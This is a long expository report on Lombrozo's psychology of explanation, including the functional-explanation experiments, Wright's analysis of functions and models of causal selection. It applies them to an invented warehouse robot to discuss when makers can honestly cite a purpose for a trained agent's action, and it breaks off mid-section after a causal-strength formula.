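# Causally relevant explanations: Lombrozo's work on function and structure, and the design of explainable agents

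## What it means for an explanation to pick out a cause

An explanation is an answer to why or how something happened. Philosophers have long argued about what makes an explanation good. Cognitive psychologists began studying the subject seriously only around the start of this century, and Tania Lombrozo, now at Princeton University, has been among the most active. In experiments and reviews, she has examined which explanations people ask for, accept and produce, and how explaining affects their later reasoning. Anyone who builds an explainable agent, a robot or program that chooses its own actions and can explain them, faces the same questions.

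One of Lombrozo's examples is a forest fire started by lightning. The fire needed oxygen as much as it needed the lightning, but people who explain the fire name the lightning and not the oxygen.

### Dependence and contrast

The explanandum is whatever a person wants explained. It can be an event such as a fire started by lightning, a property such as the sharpness of a knife, or a piece of behaviour. On the account that matters most here, the explanandum depends counterfactually on its cause, which means that if the cause had not occurred, the effect would not have occurred either. Oxygen is a cause of the fire by this test, but thunder is not, because a silent bolt would have started the same fire.

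The counterfactual test has a known weakness. If two lightning bolts strike at once and either would have started the fire, the fire doesn't depend on either bolt alone, though it would be odd to say that neither caused it. In *Causal Explanation*, Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe a rival account in which a cause must be physically connected to its effect, through a continuous mechanism or a conserved quantity such as momentum. The two accounts agree in most everyday cases. Neither determines which causes a speaker should mention, since the causes of almost anything go back to the big bang, and nobody cites the big bang to explain this year's inflation.

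Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, distinguishes the complete explanation of an event from the selected one. For example, if Carl orders carrot cake rather than chocolate cake, the complete explanation contains his stable preference, the assumption that people tend to order what they prefer, and a causal history of indefinite length. The selected explanation is the small part that someone would offer if asked, probably "carrot cake is his favourite". Causal selection is the step from the complete explanation to the selected one. Lombrozo adds that even the "complete" explanation in a person's head is likely to have large gaps.

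Part of the narrowing comes from the question. Why-questions usually contain an unspoken "rather than", and the alternative it introduces is the contrast case. According to legend, when someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. A selected explanation typically cites a condition that separates what happened from the contrast case, so "cake is delicious" doesn't explain why Carl chose carrot cake over chocolate. For the forest fire, the natural contrast is the same forest on an ordinary night, when there was just as much oxygen but no lightning. If a fire broke out in a laboratory that engineers keep free of oxygen, people would name an oxygen leak as the cause.

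Experiments support the idea that contrast matters. In a 1996 study by Denis Hilton, which Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe, participants rated the explanation that a watch broke because a hammer hit it as fairly good, relevant and likely to be true. When they learned that the blow was part of a routine test at a watch factory, their ratings of quality and relevance dropped, but their ratings of probability stayed high. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva suggest that the contrast may have shifted from this watch not breaking to some other watch breaking. Ann McGill's 1989 studies are better evidence because she manipulated the contrast directly. Doing so could eliminate a well-known asymmetry between how people explain their own behaviour and how onlookers explain it.

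### Mechanism, purpose and position

Explanations also differ in the sort of thing they cite. The usual starting point is Aristotle, who distinguished four "causes", which modern readers often take as four kinds of answer to a why-question. The efficient cause of a table is the source of the change that produced it, such as the carpenter. The final cause is what the table is for. (The material cause is the wood, and the formal cause is what makes the thing a table.)

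A mechanistic explanation cites the parts, processes or immediate causes of what is being explained. For example, a tyre is round because of the way the factory moulded it. A functional explanation, which philosophers also call teleological, cites a function, goal or purpose, such as that the tyre is round so that it rolls efficiently. Lombrozo's 2012 chapter adds formal explanation, which cites the kind of thing something is. People will accept that a tyre is round because it is a tyre, but they are much less willing to accept that it is black because it is a tyre, even though tyres are black as often as they are round.

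In many of the experiments, "mechanistic" describes any explanation that names a preceding cause, and that is the sense used here. As Lombrozo and Vasilyeva point out, psychologists elsewhere reserve "mechanism" for the intermediate steps by which a cause brings about its effect, and some philosophers reserve it for a system of organised parts.

Structural explanation comes instead from the philosophy of social science, particularly the work of Alan Garfinkel and Sally Haslanger. It explains something by the stable outside constraints that arise from the position a person or thing occupies in a larger system. In *Structural thinking about social categories*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020) begin with the claim that immigrants hold poorly paid jobs. One speaker may mean that immigrants are less capable or less hard-working, which the psychologists call an internalist construal because the reason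 is thought to lie inside the group. Another may mean that immigrants face barriers that would hold back anyone in their position.

In *The Development of Structural Thinking About Social Categories*, Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo (2018) distinguish structural causes from other outside causes. If Mary is late because of unexpected traffic, the cause is not structural, because the traffic is a passing feature of her situation and has nothing to do with any position she holds. They also separate structural constraints from triggering causes. When a woman leaves her job after having a child, the baby's arrival is the trigger, while unpaid parental leave and a gender wage gap are constraints that make this trigger lead to this outcome. In their one example from outside social life, pressing a car's accelerator makes the car move under one arrangement of its parts, but does nothing when the car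 is in neutral.

### Lombrozo's 2006 review

In *The structure and function of explanations*, Lombrozo (2006) observes that explanations vary without limit in content but not in structure. She draws on two traditions in the philosophy of science. On causal theories, an explanation identifies some or all of the causes of the explanandum. On subsumption theories, it shows that the explanandum is an instance of a general pattern. Lombrozo reads the psychological evidence as showing that people's explanations do both. They typically cite causes, and knowledge of general patterns constrains which causes people consider probable and relevant.

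A short explanation relies on far more prior belief than it states. When someone asks why a fire started, the answer "lightning" names a cause, but it also presupposes that lightning can start fires under certain conditions. The speaker and listener must already believe in this regularity for the answer to make sense. The regularity also determines which details of the case are relevant. The lightning is relevant, but it doesn't matter that it struck at 22.04 or that the fire happened on a Tuesday, because the regularity doesn't involve the hour or the weekday.

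This combined picture is best taken as a summary that fits the findings, since no direct test has favoured it over its rivals. Causal and subsumption theories agree about most ordinary cases. A virus explains a patient's disease under causal theories because it produced the disease, and under subsumption theories because the case falls under the generalisation that this virus leads to this disease. In her 2012 chapter, Lombrozo wrote that she knew of no study that had isolated cases where the theories make different predictions.

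If an explanation identifies some features as relevant, it should guide people when they judge whether a new case will resemble the old one. Bob Rehder tested this with invented categories, such as "Kehoe ants", so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants judged whether a property of one ant would also belong to another ant that shared many or few of its features. Without an explanation, they relied on overall similarity. When Rehder told them that one particular feature caused the property, similarity had almost no effect, and they extended the property to whichever ants had that feature.

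People do much the same with explanations they come up with themselves. Novices who were told that herring and tuna share a disease expected to find it in wolffish, a similar animal, more than in dolphins. Fishing experts could work out that tuna might catch the disease by eating infected herring, and that dolphins eat herring too, so they relied less on similarity and extended the disease to dolphins.

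Explaining something also leads people to draw on some of their prior beliefs and overlook possibilities that do not fit them. In one line of research Lombrozo reviews, children and adults learned that cars of a certain colour and size had better mileage. The evidence could not show which feature was responsible, but participants credited size and ignored colour. They became more willing to consider colour once an experimenter suggested how it might matter, for instance by affecting the driver's mood. Ignoring colour is sensible if one's beliefs about cars are right, but Lombrozo notes that the same habit keeps people from correcting beliefs that are wrong.

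Lombrozo gives three reasons for thinking that explanations contribute something beyond the causal knowledge they express. A sceptic could accept everything said so far and still deny that they do, because explanations might be only the form in which people express that knowledge.

Lombrozo's first argument is that an explanation filters causal knowledge. A person may know many causal facts about forests, and explaining a particular forest fire picks out the few that matter. The argument depends on the structure she has just described, so it is only as strong as that description.

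In experiments, people who explain why a claim might be true come to think it more probable, even when the claim is hypothetical. This happened when participants explained why a psychiatric patient might commit suicide or why risk-takers might make better firefighters. Explaining the opposite afterwards weakened the effect. The participants already had the relevant knowledge, so they seem not to have used it until they had to explain. But any exercise that makes people dwell on a possibility might have the same effect, and the finding as Lombrozo reports it does not rule that out.

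Lombrozo's last reason is that explanations have properties that bare causal statements lack, such as simplicity and generality, and these properties affect how probable people think an explanation is. In a later experiment of hers, participants diagnosed sick aliens whose two symptoms could come from one disease or from two. Many chose the single disease even when the frequencies made two diseases more likely, which shows that the preference for simple explanations can lead to mistakes. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva report that this preference disappeared once participants were told outright that the complex diagnosis was the most likely. Still, this is the most telling of the three reasons, because a person who used only causal knowledge and frequencies should not have had the preference at all.

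### Two words with several meanings

The terms "structure" and "function" can be confusing in this research because each has more than one meaning. In the title of the 2006 review, they refer to the structure of an explanation and the function of explaining, not to kinds of explanation. But a box in the same review discusses final causes, which are functional explanations, and that year Lombrozo and Susan Carey also published *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, whose title uses both senses of "function". Lombrozo's work on social structure, with Vasilyeva, came years later.

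| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of an explanation | How it is put together: the cause it cites and the pattern it relies on | "Lightning", plus the belief that lightning can start fires |
| Function of explaining | What explaining does for the person who explains or listens | Knowing why one forest burned helps a ranger foresee the next fire |
| Functional explanation | An explanation that cites a function, goal or purpose | The tyre is round so that it rolls |
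| Structural explanation | An explanation that cites stable constraints on a position in a larger system | Mothers leave their jobs because parental leave is unpaid |

These ideas come from different papers. The experiments contrast functional explanations with mechanistic ones, and structural explanations with internalist ones, so "functional" and "structural" do not name two competing theories. Lombrozo's later reviews support this reading. The 2012 chapter discusses the structure, functions and kinds of explanations under separate headings, and it allows that two kinds may differ in structure, in function, in both or in neither. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva say that there is no agreed taxonomy of explanations, and they count functional explanations as a type of causal explanation.

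Lombrozo (2011), in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, argues that explaining helps people predict and control what happens to them, an idea she and Carey had developed as Explanation for Export. She borrows an example from the psychologist Fritz Heider, who finds sand on his desk and wants to know where it came from, since only then can he hope to keep the desk clear. But she does not claim that people explain things with these benefits in mind. In her 2012 chapter, she warns that explaining may have several functions, and that some of people's preferences about explanations could be by-products of something else. A preference for simple explanations, for example, might come from limited working memory.

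### A warehouse robot

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A warehouse robot making a delivery takes the long aisle. A pallet blocks the short one, as happens on 1 trip in 10. The robot's navigation system works, as it does on 99 trips in 100. Developers trained the robot with rewards for punctual delivery and penalties for collisions. A site rule forbids waiting in aisles.

Suppose the robot would have taken the short aisle if the pallet had not blocked it, would never have found the detour if its navigation had been broken, and would have waited for someone to move the pallet if it had not had the rule. Then its choice of the long aisle depends on the pallet, the working navigation and the rule, just as the fire depends on both lightning and oxygen. Which of these causes to cite depends partly on the contrast the listener has in mind. A supervisor should be told about the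 pallet if she wonders why the robot took the long aisle rather than the short one, and about the rule if she wonders why it made a detour rather than waiting. The example includes frequencies because formal models of causal selection use them to predict which cause people will name.

The robot's change of route can be explained in all three ways. The mechanistic explanation is that the navigation system detected the pallet and computed another route. The functional explanation is that the robot changed route to deliver on time without hitting anything, though whether its makers are entitled to that explanation depends on what the training did. The site rule provides a structural explanation because it binds any robot that works on that floor. The pallet doesn't provide one, because it is a temporary obstacle, like Mary's traffic. Calling the rule structural stretches the term, however, because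 the experiments behind it concern social categories, and the inference that people think about a robot's position in the same way still needs to be tested.

A designer can use such explanations in two ways. In the first, the agent gives the explanation to a person. The supervisor reads "pallet in the short aisle" and knows what to fix. The 2006 review is an imperfect guide to this use because Lombrozo limited it to how individuals reason and left out both the communicative side of explanation and explanation in artificial intelligence.

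In the second use, the agent is the learner. When a trainer tells the robot that the long aisle was right because of the pallet, the trainer marks the pallet as relevant and, by not mentioning them, the hour and the weekday as irrelevant. A reward alone would not make this distinction. An agent might also learn from explanations it produces itself. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), Lombrozo argues that artificial minds can now learn this way too, without any new observations.

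## When a purpose may be given as the explanation

One explanation of the warehouse robot's detour is that it changed route to deliver on time. This explains the detour by citing a later event, since the robot turned into the long aisle minutes before it delivered anything. The robot may not even deliver on time, despite the detour. If explanations cite causes, and causes come before their effects, it is hard to see how a purpose can explain anything.

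### How a purpose can be a cause

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim pointed out that naming the goal of a human action can be a short way of naming an intention. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) illustrates this with Aristotle crossing the road to get to the other side. He reached the other side only after crossing, but his intention to reach it came before the crossing and caused it.

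This solution works only where somebody has an intention. People also say that we have eyes in order to see, and natural selection intends nothing. In his book *Teleological Explanations* (1976), the philosopher Larry Wright gave an analysis that covers both cases. He held that a function F explains a thing or a piece of behaviour X when both of these conditions hold, and not otherwise:

- X has F among its effects, and
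- X exists or occurs because it has that effect.

Seeing is a consequence of having eyes, and it helped animals with eyes survive and leave offspring, so eyes spread. A child has eyes because seeing helped her ancestors, so the seeing that explains her eyes happened before they existed. Wright called this kind of history a consequence etiology, meaning a causal process sensitive to the consequences of the changes it produces. Natural selection, intentional action and operant conditioning are all such processes. In operant conditioning, for example, a rat presses a lever more often because pressing it has produced food.

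On this analysis, the same sentence can be right or wrong depending on the history it assumes. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* applies the point to biology lessons. A student who says that an organ exists in order to do something is mistaken if she means that a designer put it there to do that, but not if she means that natural selection favoured it for doing so.

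Wright first published the idea in 1973, and Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged in *Functions* that much of the later literature had been refining it. Buller, in *Etiological theories*, calls one refinement the "selected effects" formulation. It holds that a trait has an effect as its function if selection at some point favoured the trait over alternatives because of that effect. A process can favour something only if there are alternatives to it.

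Other philosophers deny that functions explain why things exist. In *Functional analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins complained that earlier writers had assumed they do without defending the assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* sets out his own account, which leaves out history. To explain how blood circulates, a physiologist breaks circulation down into simpler capacities, works out that something must push the blood through the vessels, and finds that the heart does this. The heart's function is its contribution to the capacity of the larger system, and identifying that contribution does not explain why animals have hearts.

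Cummins also argued, against views like Wright's, that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence, since a heart can't pump until it is there. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes and disputes this argument. The case of the eyes suggests the reply that the pumping of earlier hearts helped to produce a heart, even though its own pumping did not.

Critics find Cummins's account too permissive. If a lump of dirt lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve, the dirt seems to acquire a function. The heart's thumping, which doctors listen to, also seems to be a function. Cummins replied that no objective line separates functions from other effects, and that which capacity to analyse depends on the researcher's interests. His account suits an engineer who wants to know what a laser scanner contributes to a robot's ability to avoid obstacles, but it does not help with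 the claim that the robot turned in order to deliver on time, because that claim is about why the turn happened.

Both philosophers were writing about how people ought to explain things, whereas Lombrozo and Carey wanted to know how people actually explain them. People plainly use functions to explain why things exist, so Lombrozo and Carey tested Wright's analysis as a description of ordinary judgement.

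### Sally's caves

Earlier psychologists had linked functional explanations to particular subject matter. Frank Keil, for example, found that second graders preferred to explain why plants are green by a purpose, but why emeralds are green by a mechanism. Subject matter can't settle every case, because a teapot's handle has a purpose but an accidental scratch on its spout doesn't. Lombrozo and Carey varied subject matter and causal history separately to find out which one people respond to.

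In their first experiment, 36 Harvard undergraduates each read three short stories. One set of stories is about Sally, who owns a canyon park where tourists come to picnic in the caves. The best caves are large enough to produce an audible echo. The set has three versions:

- **Design.** Sally enlarges all the caves so that they will echo more loudly.
- **Unintended process.** Tourists prefer the caves that echo. Sally doesn't realise that the echo is the reason, but she notices that larger caves are everyone's favourites, so she enlarges all of them.
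- **Accident.** Sally enlarges the caves by mistake while reinforcing them for safety. The tourists love the result because of the echoes.

The students then read the question "Why are Sally's caves large?" with five answers. The functional answer was that larger caves produce audible echoes. Another answer was about Sally's wishes, and the mechanistic answer was that she had enlarged the caves. The other two were irrelevant, including one about Sally disliking sandwiches. For each answer, students marked whether it was true and addressed the question, and if so, rated how satisfying it was from 1 to 7. Matching stories concerned satellite dishes, cats' ears, garden tools and other things. The table shows the share of students who accepted each kind of answer across all the stories.

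| Kind of answer | Design | Unintended process | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ("larger caves produce audible echoes") | 86% | 50% | 17% |
| Intention ("that's the way Sally wanted them") | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| Mechanistic ("Sally enlarged them") | 100% | 92% | 97% |

The caves are large and echo in all three versions. Only their history differs, and changing it reduced the number of students who accepted the functional answer from 31 to 6. Subject matter had no detectable effect. Even for ordinary artifacts such as hats and tools, students almost never accepted a purpose as the explanation for a feature that came about by accident. This is good evidence that a feature's useful effect can explain it only if that effect helped to bring the feature about.

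The results in the middle column are a problem for Wright's account. If larger caves had not echoed, tourists would not have preferred them and Sally would not have enlarged them. The story therefore meets both of his conditions, yet half the students rejected the functional answer. Those who accepted it gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.2, compared with 5.8 among those who accepted it after a design story.

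### Intention or pattern

Students may have lost track of a complicated story, so in the second experiment, 32 students read two stories with an unintended process and also judged counterfactual statements. In one story, Fred, a genetic engineer, sells gophers that eat weeds. Customers prefer gophers with pointy claws because these damage the weeds' roots. Fred doesn't know this, but he sees which gophers sell and gives all of them pointy claws. The crucial statement was that Fred probably wouldn't have done so if pointy claws didn't damage roots.

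Students judged such statements true 81% of the time but accepted the functional explanation only 53% of the time. So most understood the function's causal role, but many still didn't think the function explained anything. Considering the counterfactual for one story did not make them more willing to accept the functional explanation in the next. They weren't guessing, since 28 of the 32 gave the same verdict on both stories.

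Perhaps some people accept a purpose only when somebody intended it. Lombrozo and Carey suggested instead that the stories without such an intention describe an unusual sequence of events. Anyone could predict that Sally will enlarge the caves if she knows that tourists like echoes. Otherwise, they would also need to know that she copies whatever is popular without understanding why.

The third experiment tested whether people accept a purpose as an explanation only when an intention is involved. It compared selective breeding with natural selection, which are both familiar processes, but only breeding involves an intention. Each of 36 students read one story, such as one about a nocturnal lemur with large eyes that help it catch bugs in dim light. In the breeding version, anthropologists bred the lemurs with the largest eyes. In the other version, lemurs with larger eyes caught more bugs,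 lived longer and had more offspring. If an intention were required, students should have accepted the purpose more often after breeding. They accepted it 78% of the time after breeding and 94% after natural selection, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Lombrozo and Carey mention two other possible explanations for this result. People may think of natural selection as if it were intentional, or they may just be used to hearing purposes cited for evolved traits. No student accepted the answer that the lemur had wanted large eyes, which is evidence against the crudest version of the first explanation but not against the second.

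The fourth experiment manipulated the pattern. Of 72 people from the Harvard summer community, half read a single unintended story, such as the one about pointy claws. The other half first read about two earlier occasions when Fred had done the same thing. He had noticed that gophers with a high metabolism sold best, and later that gophers with large noses did, each time without knowing why. The functional explanation was accepted by 58% of the first group and 81% of the second. To test whether repetition alone explained the difference, Lombrozo and Carey gave 18 more people three accident stories in a row. Only 3 accepted the purpose, so a run of similar cases raises acceptance only if the function was a cause in those cases.

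This is the most direct evidence that people want a predictable pattern, but it is fragile. The rise from 58% to 81% is a difference of 8 people out of 36. Acceptance of the mechanistic explanation also rose, from 75% to 97%, so the examples may have made people more willing to accept any true answer. Lombrozo and Carey reply that the examples made every relevant cause look more general. This is reasonable, but hard to distinguish from a greater willingness to accept any true answer.

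In the fifth experiment, 36 Harvard students each read a story about an unintended benefit and then rated the plausibility of a similar story. In one of the three pairs of stories used, Carl sells glow-in-the-dark hats because bright hats sell well, without knowing that joggers buy them to be visible at night. He then stocks beginners' yoga books because they sell well, without knowing that joggers buy them for the stretches. Across all three pairs, the 26 students who accepted the purpose as an explanation in the first story rated the second 6.2 out of 7 for plausibility on average, while the 10 who rejected it gave 5.5. This difference was significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, but would not have been on a two-tailed test. Students who accepted the other kinds of answer did not give higher plausibility ratings than those who rejected them.

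Four of the five experiments include stories with an unintended process and no earlier examples, so comparing them gives a rough check on how stable the results are. Acceptance was 50%, 53%, 58% and 72%. These figures do not differ reliably, but the highest is close to the 81% that Lombrozo and Carey obtained by adding examples. If the comparison group in the fourth experiment had answered like the students in the fifth, the examples would have had no significant effect.

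### Explanation for Export

Lombrozo and Carey conclude that adults accept a functional explanation when the function helped bring about what it explains and did so through a process that fits a predictable pattern. The evidence for the causal condition is considerably stronger. Acceptance differed greatly between the design and accident stories, and repeating the accidents did not raise it. The evidence for the pattern condition consists of the comparison with natural selection, the 8 extra people and the one-tailed test. The five experiments involved about 230 people in total, mostly students at Harvard and similar universities.

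They explain why people would care about these two conditions with a hypothesis called Explanation for Export, according to which explaining serves to supply information that is useful for predicting and intervening in new cases. Someone who wants to intervene needs to know what causes what, because changing something that merely accompanies an effect will not change the effect. A function that played no causal role is therefore useless for intervention. But any event has too many causes to pass on, so an explainer should choose those that will make a difference elsewhere. Such causes vary from one situation to another, go together with the effect and occur often enough to be worth noticing. Among the causes of a forest fire, an unattended campfire meets this description, but oxygen does not, because it hardly varies.

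Knowing a function helps to predict the next case if the process usually works through functions, as design and natural selection do. For example, knowing that large caves echo helps to predict what an informed park owner will do. It helps little with an owner like Sally in the unintended story, unless one also knows her peculiar way of making decisions. After two or three examples of her behaviour, the function becomes useful for prediction again, so acceptance of the functional explanation should rise.

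The hypothesis overlaps with philosophical theories in which explanations cite the causes that made a difference, and it adds a reason why people would want to know those causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had suggested a related idea in 2001, that an adequate explanation gives a sense of comprehension because of the "transportability" of its causal relationships.

Lombrozo and Carey devised Explanation for Export to account for results they had not expected, so those results can't also serve as a test of it. Some later work fits it. In a study Lombrozo describes, preschool children either explained or observed a toy made of coloured gears. Those who explained it learned more about how it worked but remembered less about details such as a gear's colour. We would expect this if explaining directs attention to information useful for intervening, but it doesn't show that explaining exists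 for that reason.

### Purposes that people accept too readily

The students in these experiments learned the causal history from the stories. Outside the laboratory, people often have to guess it, and they accept many purpose-based explanations that they shouldn't.

Deborah Kelemen has documented this most fully. She asked elementary school children to choose an explanation for why rocks are pointy, and most preferred the answer that it lets animals scratch themselves to the answer that bits of material piled up over a long time. Western adults usually reject such purposes for rocks and mountains, but in *The human function compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) found that undergraduates under time pressure were more likely to accept similar statements, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. Kelemen and other colleagues later found similar errors in professional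 physical scientists. She interprets these findings to mean that people explain by purpose as a default and learn only gradually, through education, to restrict the habit.

These findings needn't contradict the causal condition. In one of Kelemen's studies, the natural things for which children accepted a purpose tended to be ones they thought someone had made. A child who believes that somebody made rocks pointy for the animals has a consequence etiology in mind, though a false one. Lombrozo and Carey leave open another possibility, that young children ignore causal history. Research on artifacts suggests that children start to consider history around age five.

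There is also some evidence against purposes being a general default. In *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018) introduced 60 four- and five-year-olds to ponds, caves and stars on an invented planet. Some children heard purposes, such as that caves are dark so that animals can hide in them. Others heard mechanisms, such as that the caves have no holes for light to shine through, and a third group heard no explanations. Children learned both kinds of explanation equally well, whereas they should have learned purposes more easily if purposes were the default. When the children who had heard no explanations explained new things on Earth, such as a deep canyon, they offered an average of 2.4 mechanisms out of 5 and 0.35 purposes. With 20 children in each group, the study could have missed a small bias,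 and the particular items may have prompted mechanisms.

Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, propose that people judge a proposed purpose by how well it fits the thing's form. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, has a long, thin finger well suited to pulling grubs out of logs, so it is easy to believe that it has the finger for that purpose. Fit is a sensible clue because a close match between form and function seldom arises by chance. But it can mislead, since noses are very good at holding up glasses and did not evolve to do it.

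They ran five studies with 852 American adults recruited online. In the first two, participants evaluated explanations of the traits of invented animals, such as the large paws of "yugrens". They found an explanation more satisfying when it gave more detail about how the trait had evolved, but the added detail made much less difference when the explanation also included the trait's function. In the next two, participants rated how well the trait fit its function. These ratings were better predictors of which explanations they preferred than their ratings of how useful the trait was or how important the function was for survival. But fit accounted for at most 23% of the variation in preferences.

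In the fifth study, which bears most directly on mistaken purposes, participants judged 100 statements true or false, either with no time limit or within about four seconds each. Thirty of the statements gave scientifically unwarranted purposes, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, and participants accepted 52% of these. Each additional point of rated fit on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 under time pressure and by about 2.1 without it. Time pressure increased errors on the control statements about as much as on the unwarranted purposes, which weakens the case that people fall back on purposes in particular when they have no time to think.

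Participants rated fit after judging the statements, so they might have given high ratings to whatever they had already accepted. Liquin and Lombrozo give reasons to doubt this. Time pressure changed which statements people accepted but not how they rated fit. People also gave high ratings where the purpose reverses the true order of causes. For example, they rated the fit between colliding particles and producing chemical reactions at 6 out of 7, although the reactions occur because the particles collide. On balance, fit probably influences acceptance. Liquin and Lombrozo did not vary causal histories as the 2006 experiments had, so their studies extend that work but do not replicate it.

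People will tend to believe an agent's stated purpose if its behaviour looks well suited to that purpose, so their agreement gives a designer only weak evidence that the purpose is genuine.

### A check for trained agents

The causal condition suggests a better test. Before an agent's makers say that it acted to achieve a result, they can ask whether it would still act this way if the act had not led to that result in training. If it would, the result played no part in producing the behaviour, and they should not cite it as the purpose. Otherwise, the result has the causal role that Wright's analysis requires.

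Applying Wright's analysis to trained agents is an inference. His analysis covers operant conditioning, and training by reward is similar. A program tries various actions, and an algorithm makes those that earn more reward more likely in future. This process is sensitive to consequences, so it seems to count as a consequence etiology. But Lombrozo and Carey's participants read about park owners, engineers and lemurs, not trained machines, so these experiments do not show whether people would accept a purpose for a robot under the same conditions.

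The site rule already explains why the warehouse robot didn't wait, so for this check punctuality has to explain why it chose the long aisle over its other options. Suppose it could drive into the pallet, return to the depot or take the long aisle, and that it tried all three in training. It earned 1 point for a punctual delivery, lost 5 for a collision and was scored on nothing else. Trips by the long aisle arrived on time 8 times out of 10, so they earned 0.8 points on average, compared with 0 for returning to the depot and −5 for hitting the pallet.

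The makers can now imagine training in which the long aisle did not lead to the result they want to cite.

| Claimed purpose of the detour | Imagined change to training | Average reward for the detour | Can the makers cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To deliver on time | Trips by the long aisle always arrive late | 0, no better than returning to the depot | Yes |
| To avoid a collision | Trips by the long aisle always include one collision | −4.2, worse than returning to the depot | Yes |
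| To give workers room to clear the pallet | Detours leave the workers no extra room | 0.8, as before | No |

The purpose in the last row is like the echoes in the accident story. The detour helps the workers, but helping them played no part in the training. A supervisor could also easily believe this purpose, since keeping out of an aisle fits with letting people work there.

Some purposes contribute to an action only indirectly. The developers may have rewarded punctuality because late deliveries lose customers. If so, the goal of keeping customers contributed to the detour through their choice of reward. That goal explains well why they trained the robot as they did, but using it to explain one turn in one aisle is likely to puzzle a supervisor who knows nothing about that choice.

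The result of the check is also different if engineers wrote the detour into the navigation software by hand and training never altered it. No change to the training would remove the detour, so the detour's purpose can't come from the training. The engineers can still cite punctuality if that is why they wrote the software that way, but the purpose then comes from design.

Other agents plan as they act. If the robot estimates its arrival time by each route and chooses the one that meets the deadline, arriving on time is its goal in roughly the way that reaching the other side of the road was Aristotle's. Developers can test for such a goal without retraining the robot, by changing the deadline and seeing whether the route changes. A robot can fail this test and still pass the check on its training, because Wright's analysis doesn't require the robot to represent the deadline. The explanation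 "to deliver on time" would then be true of how the detour arose, but a supervisor might wrongly take it to mean that the robot was tracking the time.

Like all simple counterfactual tests, the check fails when either of two causes would be enough on its own. Suppose the developers had also given the robot 1 point for mapping the long aisle. It would then still take the detour if only one of the rewards were removed, just as the forest would have burned with only one of the two lightning bolts, and the check would wrongly reject both purposes. The remedy is to remove the results together as well as one at a time. In practice, that means retraining the robot in simulation several times with the relevant links cut, since chance affects what a program learns.

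A purpose that passes must also meet the pattern condition. The robot met a blocked aisle on about 1 trip in 10, so 1,000 training trips would have given it about 100 chances to learn how to handle pallets. But the supervisor will take "to deliver on time" to mean that the robot will also go round other obstacles, such as a parked forklift or a wet floor. The makers should test such cases before they let the robot cite the purpose. If it goes round pallets but returns to the depot when it meets a forklift, the supervisor can predict its next trip better from "there was a pallet in the way" than from the purpose.

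## Which causes to mention

The warehouse robot's detour depended on the pallet, the robot's working navigation, and the rule against waiting in aisles. A supervisor who asks about the detour wants to hear one or perhaps two of these causes, so the agent has to choose which to mention.

Research on causal selection suggests a procedure with four steps:

1. List the causes that contributed to the event.
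2. Fix the contrast case.
3. Score the candidates.
4. Drop what the listener already knows.

Most of the disagreement among researchers concerns the scoring.

### Listing the causes

For a long time philosophers were interested in what causes an event has, not in how people choose which one to mention. The philosopher David Lewis developed a counterfactual theory meant to cover everything that contributes to an event. He wrote in 1973 that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out one contributor as "the" cause. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, quotes the remark and argues that Lewis was too dismissive, because people's selections follow regular patterns and often serve a sensible goal.

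The simple counterfactual test leaves some causes off the list. If a pallet and a parked forklift each block the short aisle, the detour depends on neither, just as the forest fire depended on neither of two lightning bolts. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) describes the usual repair, which is to imagine that one cause is absent and then test the other. Without the forklift, the detour would have depended on the pallet, so the pallet goes on the list. The forklift goes on the list by the same reasoning.

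Michael Strevens offers a way to shorten the list. His "kairetic" account, from the book *Depth* (2008), starts with a set of causal facts that together guarantee the event. It removes any fact that isn't needed to guarantee the event, then makes the remaining facts as abstract as possible while they still guarantee it. The facts left are the ones that made a difference. For the detour, this removes the pallet's colour and replaces its exact width with "too wide to pass".

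Strevens's method keeps the pallet, the navigation and the rule, so the robot can't use it to choose which of them to mention. He didn't intend it for that purpose. He thinks philosophers should study the conventions of communication only as astronomers study the atmosphere, in order to see past it to the stars.

Some evidence suggests that listing an event's causes and choosing among them are separate judgements. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, but it contributed nothing. Woodward reports forthcoming experiments by Patricia Cheng and colleagues with simulated collisions of this kind. Participants gave the first object the highest possible rating as a cause and the second a rating of zero, however often each kind of event occurred. Frequency affects which contributing cause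 people choose, but it does not lead them to count something that contributed nothing as a cause. An agent should therefore use its records to establish what contributed to an event before it considers what is usual.

### Abnormal causes

In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe proposed that people single out the abnormal cause. A cause can be abnormal because it is rare, like lightning, or because it breaks a rule. In a well-known experiment, participants read about a secretary who keeps pens on her desk that staff may take but faculty may not. A staff member and a professor each take one, which leaves the secretary without a pen to write down an important message. Both acts were necessary for the problem, but participants agreed more strongly that the professor caused it. On Hitchcock and Knobe's view, this makes sense because the professor's behaviour is what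 ought to change.

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe turned the idea into a formula in 2017. It gives each cause a strength:

strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Here p is how readily people imagine the cause occurring, which depends on how often it occurs and on the rules. Necessity is 1 if the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the cause would produce the effect in a situation that lacks both.

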